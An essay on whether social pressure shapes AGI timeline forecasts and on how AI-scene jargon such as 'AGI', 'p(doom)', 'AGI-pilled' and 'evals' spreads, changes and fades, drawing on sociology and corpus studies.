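At first only one engineer says that AGI is far off, because everybody else is waiting for at least two colleagues to say so first. A visitor would conclude that nine out of ten expect AGI soon. Then one engineer becomes willing to speak after one colleague instead of two. Once she speaks, the third engineer does too, and so on until only the tenth is silent, though nobody's opinion of AGI has changed.

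Karpathy's interview might have set off something like this. It came a few weeks after Richard Sutton, another eminent AI researcher, had called language models a dead end, and Roytburg quotes a podcast host who wrote that the tech community was "experiencing whiplash". But several forecasters had already publicly pushed their dates later. FutureSearch records that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2028 to 2029 that August, and that another *AI 2027* forecaster, Eli Lifland, gave a median of about 2032 in June. They explained their reasons and don't appear to have suffered for it. Well-known forecasters, at least, could name a later date, though neither of these two named one as distant as 2060.

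A better test would ask people the same question twice, once anonymously and once in front of their colleagues. The poster who argued with Ngo had done something slightly similar, asking people for their "inside views", based on their own reading of the arguments, and for their views after considering everything, including other people's opinions. The inside views gave notably earlier dates, which the poster took as weak evidence that other people's opinions were making timelines longer. This doesn't show that anyone was hiding their views, because people can sensibly and sincerely defer to others.

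Kuran's theory explains why people keep quiet, but some people also attack an opinion they privately share. The sociologists Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy examined this in "The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms" (2009). They suspected that people who have given in to social pressure worry about looking insincere, and criticise dissenters to prove they mean what they say.

In one experiment, participants tasted wine and saw ratings, supposedly from the other tasters, that were hard to reconcile with how the wine tasted. Many went along with the group. When participants then evaluated the other tasters, those who had conformed rated the one dissenter more harshly if the others could see their evaluations than if they answered in private. The sociologists found the same pattern with an obscure academic text. Such criticism can help conformers pass as sincere, since observers in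 a third study judged people who criticised a dissenter to be more sincere believers than people who merely conformed.

On this account, an engineer who doubts that AGI is near but has told her team it will arrive in 2028 might be the first to call a colleague's doubts "cope". Others would then think she believed her own forecast, and anyone else with doubts would be more careful about voicing them. Nobody has run such an experiment with opinions about AI. The wine tasters could judge the wine by tasting it, but an engineer can't be sure when AGI will arrive, and she may change her forecast because her colleagues know more than she does.

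Carol Cohn's "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987) examines the language of American nuclear strategists, among whom she spent a year. They called civilian deaths "collateral damage". When she asked questions in ordinary English, they treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she learned their language. It was fun to speak and gave her a sense of control, but as she became fluent, she found it harder to express her own concerns. The strategists had no word for peace. Their closest term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons, and anybody who said "peace" sounded like an activist rather than an expert.

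AI talk is less restrictive, since someone asked for her timelines can answer "2070" and still be using the scene's vocabulary. It is harder to answer that AGI isn't the kind of thing that arrives on a date, or that dates are the wrong subject. Toner recalls that people with long timelines used to argue for attending to bias, surveillance and poor working conditions instead, which sounds like changing the subject in a conversation about timelines.

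Ord shows that a fluent speaker can get around this. In the Forethought essay he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers below can sensibly plan for walking through it, but once they are in the mist they can't say exactly when they entered the cloud. He uses the scene's own terms to explain why a single date misleads people. Cohn found that kind of argument very difficult to make in the language of nuclear strategy. But Ord needed a long essay to make it, and a guest at a party can say only about a sentence.

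### The dispute over "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, published the essay "The AI Timelines Scam" on LessWrong. She argued that several pressures were pushing people to state earlier timelines. Forecasts of imminent AGI attracted money and attention, she wrote, and some believers kept their reasons secret for fear of speeding up dangerous research, which made their claims hard to check.

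Taylor also quoted Twitter replies to Gary Marcus, who had long said that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was not enough on its own. She read the replies as a sign that the field discouraged such criticism. The example turned out to be weak. A commenter pointed out that Marcus had been comparing a leading researcher's remarks to things he himself had said since 2012, and that people seemed to object because he was claiming credit. One of the people Taylor had quoted then wrote that she had taken him slightly out of context. He added that Marcus liked to talk optimistically about AGI in the fairly near future, and that he himself was considerably more skeptical. Taylor apologised and linked to his reply.

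Scott Alexander objected that "scam" was the wrong word for people who honestly report a biased opinion. He granted that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. He added that a foolish argument for early AGI doesn't show that AGI is far off, and that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias in favour of long timelines. Taylor accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, but denied that such an essay would have been as convincing.

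A different commenter thought that AI researchers were biased mainly towards long timelines. Many had lived through the "AI winters", when funding dried up after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and they associated short timelines with hype. The commenter listed Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and other leading figures who had said publicly that AGI was a long way off. If this was right, a young researcher in 2019 who told her professors "ten years" risked more than one who told them "fifty". The poster who argued with Ngo said that the wider public also found short timelines crazier than long ones, and that people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so.

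A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wondered whether this kind of social pressure had also more or less settled the conclusion of Cotra's report in advance. If so, had she estimated one important input correctly, other inputs would have changed to keep the result sounding reasonable. The commenter raised this as only one possibility and didn't accuse her of deceiving anyone.

Six years after Taylor's essay, a commenter from the original discussion admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects. The commenter wrote that the boosters had been "straightforwardly directionally correct" in 2019 when they said people underrated AI. The boosters had also made bad arguments, and "AGI" might have been the wrong word for what they saw coming. Taylor may have been right about the incentives, but anyone who concluded from them that AI would disappoint was wrong.

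### Doubters who kept their standing

Some people with later forecasts are well established in the scene. *AI 2027* published a dissenting estimate from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to its timeline forecast. FutureSearch predicted that AI would take about three times as long to reach superhuman coding as the other forecasters expected. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work, and Forethought presents his forecast as a good example of a serious expert's long timelines. Ord, who helped to found effective altruism, gives only about a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within five years. Karpathy made his case on a podcast with more than a million followers.

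The well-known doubters who kept their standing all had reputations to protect them. A junior engineer who says at lunch that AGI will arrive in 2045 and isn't invited to the next dinner will probably never find out why, and no reporter will write about it. There is therefore much less evidence about beginners, who have the most to lose.

In October 2025 Karpathy said that agents "just don't work", but he soon changed his mind. In November he was still writing about 80 per cent of his code by hand, and by December agents were writing about 80 per cent of it. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he attributed the change to agents crossing "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. He also warned that they still made careless conceptual errors and needed watching "like a hawk". He didn't give a new date for AGI. If he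 had been giving in to social pressure from the AI scene, he would more likely have announced a shorter timeline and left out the errors.

Wider opinion moved in both directions. In a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) recalls making a video six months earlier about why so many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year. By the time he released it, opinion was already shifting back as evidence of faster progress came in. Constant social pressure to predict early dates can't by itself explain why timelines lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026, but disappointing and then impressive AI systems can. The pressure could still have kept everybody's dates somewhat too early throughout.

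Some doubters have changed their minds without being shamed into it. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls people who decided about a decade earlier to devote their careers to AI. He had thought it "a pretty bad bet", but writes that it turned out better than he could have imagined. Someone who still holds his old view will have less standing in San Francisco than in 2015, and that would be true even if nobody there had ever said "AGI-pilled".

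People who give early dates run a similar risk. Ord expects that in 2027 some critics will dismiss *AI 2027*, and perhaps everyone associated with it, because many news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2030.

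## What happens when outsiders learn the words

If people in the San Francisco scene value a word mainly because outsiders don't know it, they should lose interest when outsiders start using it. They might drop the word, say it only as a joke, or give it a new meaning that newcomers would get wrong. If they value the word for what it describes, they should keep using it even after many outsiders pick it up.

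In the imaginary café described earlier, people in AI were thirty times as likely as other customers to say "timelines", so a stranger who used the word had a 77 per cent chance of working in AI. If the other customers start using it ten times as often, the ratio falls to three and the chance to 25 per cent. The word is then a poor way to spot a colleague, though people can still use it to ask quickly when AGI will arrive.

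If insiders keep using a word after outsiders adopt it, the word probably had some value besides obscurity. Its disappearance is harder to interpret, because people also stop using words when the thing described goes away. It also matters who still uses the word. The Walrus' *Don’t Blame the Internet for New Slang* mentions "bae", which mostly African Americans used on Twitter until around 2014, when white users took it up, followed by brands. A count of all tweets containing "bae" couldn't show whether its first users had stopped using it.

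### Why some group words last

*Niche as a determinant of word fate in online groups* (Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter, 2011) followed the vocabulary of two forums on Usenet, a discussion network older than the web. One forum, on the Linux operating system, had about 129,000 users between 1993 and 2008. The other, on hip-hop, had about 38,000 between 1995 and 2008. The researchers compared how often each word appeared with how many different people used it.

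They divided the number of people who used a word by the number expected to use it if it appeared at random. In an invented example, 100 people each write 1,000 words, and a slang term appears 100 times in all. If those appearances were random, each person would have a probability of 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent, of using the term at least once, so about 63 people would be expected to use it. If only 25 do, the score is 25 ÷ 63, or about 0.4. Around the start of 1998, members of the Linux forum wrote "thanks" and "redhat", the name of a Linux company, almost equally often, but "thanks" scored 1.19 and "redhat" 0.75.

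Words that scored about 0.4 tended to become rarer over the next two years, while words that scored about 1 tended to hold steady or become more common. This was true in both forums and for every pair of dates the researchers compared. The number of people using a word predicted its future better than the number of discussions it appeared in, and far better than its frequency. A word that became common because a few enthusiasts kept repeating it was likely to decline.

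So keeping a word within a clique doesn't seem to protect it. But these results concern spread within a forum, and a word used by every member of the Linux forum could still have been unknown outside it.

Altmann and colleagues also compared new slang with new names for products and public figures. Names such as "eminem" and "ssh", a tool for connecting securely to another computer, could start with very few users and still spread, because events outside the forum gave people a reason to mention them. Slang such as "prolly" had an ordinary equivalent, so choosing it showed something about the speaker. Some of the names started with fewer users than any of the slang words did. The comparison included only words that succeeded, so it can't show how many slang words failed. "AGI" resembles the names, since each new model gives people a reason to mention it, while "AGI-pilled" is closer to "prolly".

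Stewart and Eisenstein (2017), in *Making "fetch" happen*, found that the number of people using a word mattered less to its growth than the range of phrases it fitted into. They examined 1.6 billion Reddit comments from June 2013 to May 2016 and identified 1,120 informal words that were growing, such as "tbh" (to be honest), and 530 that had risen and then fallen, such as "rekd" (wrecked). They measured how widely each word had spread across users, discussions and communities. To measure its range of phrases, they counted the distinct three-word sequences containing it and compared the total with what they would expect for a word that common.

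The variety of phrases a word appeared in was the best guide to whether it would grow. In samples with equal numbers of growing and declining words, a word in the bottom tenth for variety had a less than 40 per cent chance of growing, compared with nearly 70 per cent in the top tenth. Spread across communities raised the chance to 60 per cent at most. Each extra point on the variety scale was also associated with a roughly 28 per cent lower risk that a word would start to decline at any given time, while the number of users made no detectable difference. "Kinda", which grew, had appeared in a wider range of phrases for its frequency than "sorta", which declined. But variety explained only about 1.3 per cent of the differences in how much the growing words' frequency changed over two years.

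The two studies may disagree because Altmann and colleagues included names, which Stewart and Eisenstein left out. Reddit is also split into many communities, so a word that many people use in one may never spread to another.

"Timelines" fits into many phrases. People have short timelines, update their timelines and ask whose timelines have slipped. "P(doom)" mostly comes after "my" or "your" and before a number, so on the Reddit evidence "timelines" has better prospects. That evidence is less useful for "feel the AGI" or "AGI-pilled", because Stewart and Eisenstein didn't study set phrases or the effect of word endings. Neither team tested the prediction that a word's first users give it up when other people arrive.

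### Glossaries for outsiders

By the autumn of 2026, anyone could look up the vocabulary. The site sf-isms listed 90 entries in September. They are partly jokes, and the site says it catalogues slang "with the seriousness it does not entirely deserve". Its entry for "high agency" calls the phrase San Francisco's highest compliment and "its most abused bio line". That kind of mockery fits the prediction, though it targets San Franciscans who flatter themselves rather than outsiders. The site has an entry for "Claude-pilled" but none for "AGI-pilled", perhaps because nobody has suggested it.

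In October, *The colorful and cranky language of the AI era* (Etzioni and Weld, 2026) defined more than 35 phrases, including "p(doom)", "deepfakes" and "AI slop", for readers of GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Etzioni and Weld, both computer scientists, also made up a few words, including "agentsomnia", so they evidently expected readers to find AI jargon funny.

Zeteo's *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026) was more earnest, offering general readers nine terms they would need to understand the "AI apocalypse", starting with AGI. To explain what AGI would add to today's chatbots, it pointed out that people can have relationships and make their own decisions. OpenAI's definition is about outperforming people at economically valuable work and doesn't mention relationships. Zeteo also called AGI hypothetical, less than three weeks after Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". A reader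 who learned the term from this explainer could easily misunderstand an OpenAI engineer who used it.

Editors publish glossaries when they expect readers to come across words they don't know. These three glossaries are good evidence that outsiders now encounter the vocabulary, though only weak evidence that they use it.

### The retreat from "AGI"

"AGI" has spread furthest, and in 2025 the companies that had popularised it began to avoid it. In January, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The company's head of sales had named her team the "AGI Sherpas". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by August Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

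In December, The Verge's *It's the great AGI rebrand* (2025), by Hayden Field, listed companies' replacements for "AGI". Meta had "personal superintelligence", Microsoft "humanist superintelligence", Amazon "useful general intelligence" and Anthropic "powerful AI". The article opens by comparing "AGI" to "rizz", a teenage slang word for charm, which lost its appeal when grandparents started asking what it meant. The comparison would fit the prediction, but none of the executives quoted complained that the wrong people were using "AGI".

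Those who backed away from the term "AGI" mostly complained that it was vague or overhyped. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said people's definitions differed so much that the difficulty of the problem "varies by factors of a trillion". Toner makes the same complaint and lists definitions ranging from AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks to a program with its own worries and feelings. The term had been vague for years, though, and "personal superintelligence" is no clearer. Dario Amodei was already calling "AGI" a marketing term in January 2025, before the retreat.

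The executives may have been embarrassed for a different reason. GPT-5 disappointed people that August, and anyone who had promised AGI within a year or two had good reason to change the subject. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* suggested that the industry was backing away because language models could never reach AGI. Progress in 2026 has made that look wrong, but some executives may have feared it at the time.

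Companies also had a commercial reason to change the term. They had spent years warning that AGI might destroy everything, and by 2025, according to The Verge, the public had turned against the idea. Microsoft launched its replacement term on a website headed "Approachable Intelligence", with soft colours and paintings of nature. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation and that it was smarter for companies to discuss AGI privately with investors. Tegmark was guessing at a motive, but public fear explains why the new names sound so friendly.

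OpenAI and Microsoft also had a legal reason to be careful. Under terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until an expert panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from 2019 to 27 April 2026, when the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

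The contract explains Microsoft's caution better than OpenAI's, because Microsoft stood to lose money and rights if AGI arrived, while OpenAI stood to gain. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AGI as the contract defined it wouldn't be achieved soon. The clause can't explain why the whole industry changed its language in 2025, because it didn't bind Meta or Amazon and had been in force all the while everyone was talking about AGI.

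The term "AGI" soon came back into use. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI already existed. By September, according to Zeteo, Altman was saying that OpenAI would reach it by the end of the year. Then, at the release of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler thought the remark flippant and predicted that every headline would quote it. Axios quoted it in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

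By then the clause had been gone for four months, the models were far better, and OpenAI was planning to list its shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* treats the planned listing as part of the context for Brockman's phrase. Any of these could have encouraged OpenAI to use the word again, and they came too close together to separate their effects. Huang had used the word before the clause ended, but Nvidia wasn't a party to it.

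This return is hard to reconcile with the idea that executives dropped "AGI" because outsiders had learned it, since even more outsiders knew it in September 2026. Brockman did use the word more loosely. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, Axios reports. He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in one big moment, according to Fortune (2026). Insiders who wanted to keep the word to themselves probably wouldn't let the public decide when it applied.

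Executives talking to reporters may follow different rules from engineers talking at a party. Goldman noticed that executives at Anthropic and DeepMind were still calling themselves "AGI-pilled" while others were playing down AGI. Using the label at such a time shows that the speaker still believes in AGI, which using the word "AGI" alone doesn't.

### "Tokenmaxxing" and "evals"

*Every AI word of 2026, month by month* (Keser, 2026) counts how often 19 AI engineering terms appeared on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Mentions of "tokenmaxxing", slang for using as many tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process) as possible, fell from 142 in June 2026 to 25 in the latest month. Mentions of "evals", which are tests of how well an AI system performs, held steady.

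That looks like a joke dying while a useful word survives, but some of Keser's other terms don't fit the pattern:

| Term | Mentions in busiest month | Latest month | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context engineering | 150 (July 2025) | 16 | 11% |
| Prompt engineering | 315 (April 2023) | 44 | 14% |
| Tokenmaxxing | 142 (June 2026) | 25 | 18% |
| Vibe coding | 1,772 (February 2026) | 1,213 | 68% |
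| Evals | 241 (October 2026) | 238 | 99% |

"Prompt engineering" means wording instructions to a model, and "context engineering" means choosing what information to give it. Both are sober descriptions, and mentions of both fell further from their peaks than mentions of "tokenmaxxing" did. Mentions of "vibe coding", a jokey name for letting AI write a program without much checking, fell by a third.

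The table's comparison favours "evals" because the term had only just peaked. Comparing the latest three months with the three before is fairer, and by that measure "evals" grew by about a fifth, "vibe coding" stayed level and "tokenmaxxing" fell by about 70 per cent. But the share of talks mentioning evals fell from 9 per cent at an AI engineering conference in July to 2 per cent at another in November. The second conference was about coding, so its speakers may have had other interests.

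Like the names on Usenet, some terms depended on events outside the forum. Mentions of "personal agents" fell from 2,963 in February to 450, mostly because people stopped talking about one program, OpenClaw. Keser thinks people gave up building their own agents once the big labs released theirs.

The word "harness", meaning the software around a model that lets it use tools, is the closest thing to a test of the prediction, because builders took it up before most commenters did. The number of new projects described as harnesses on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rose from 73 in January to 311 in April. Mentions on Hacker News peaked in August. If builders had valued the word for its exclusivity, they should have dropped it around then, but the number of new harness projects in the latest three months was only about a tenth lower than in the three before. This is a weak test,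 however, because Hacker News readers are hardly outsiders to programming.

All of these are trade words. A programmer who says "evals" reveals something about her job but not when she expects AGI, so Keser's counts apply to "AGI-pilled" and "p(doom)" only by analogy. "Tokenmaxxing" is the closest to an identity word because it describes a habit people can boast about or ridicule.

### "P(doom)", "AGI-pilled" and "doomer"

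Nobody seems to have published monthly counts for "p(doom)" or "AGI-pilled", so the evidence is a handful of examples with known dates. ABC News explained "p(doom)" to Australians in 2023, Isaac King urged people to drop the term in 2024, and Liam Robins still published his own p(doom) in 2026. People may have kept using the term because they like having a short name for the number. Or outsiders who recognise it may still rarely announce a p(doom) of their own, in which case doing so is still a sign of membership.

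The prediction fits "AGI-pilled" better. In August 2025 Goldman found that some people used the term to mean only a belief that models would keep improving. The following June, after journalists had spread the term, roon described a flattering use of it, for a person who reasons well about the future. Insiders may have redefined the term once outsiders had learned it, but roon may have been describing an older usage.

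As officials and companies applied "doomer" to more and more people, accelerationists had no reason to stop using it. They used the word to discredit their opponents, which is easier when the audience knows what it means.
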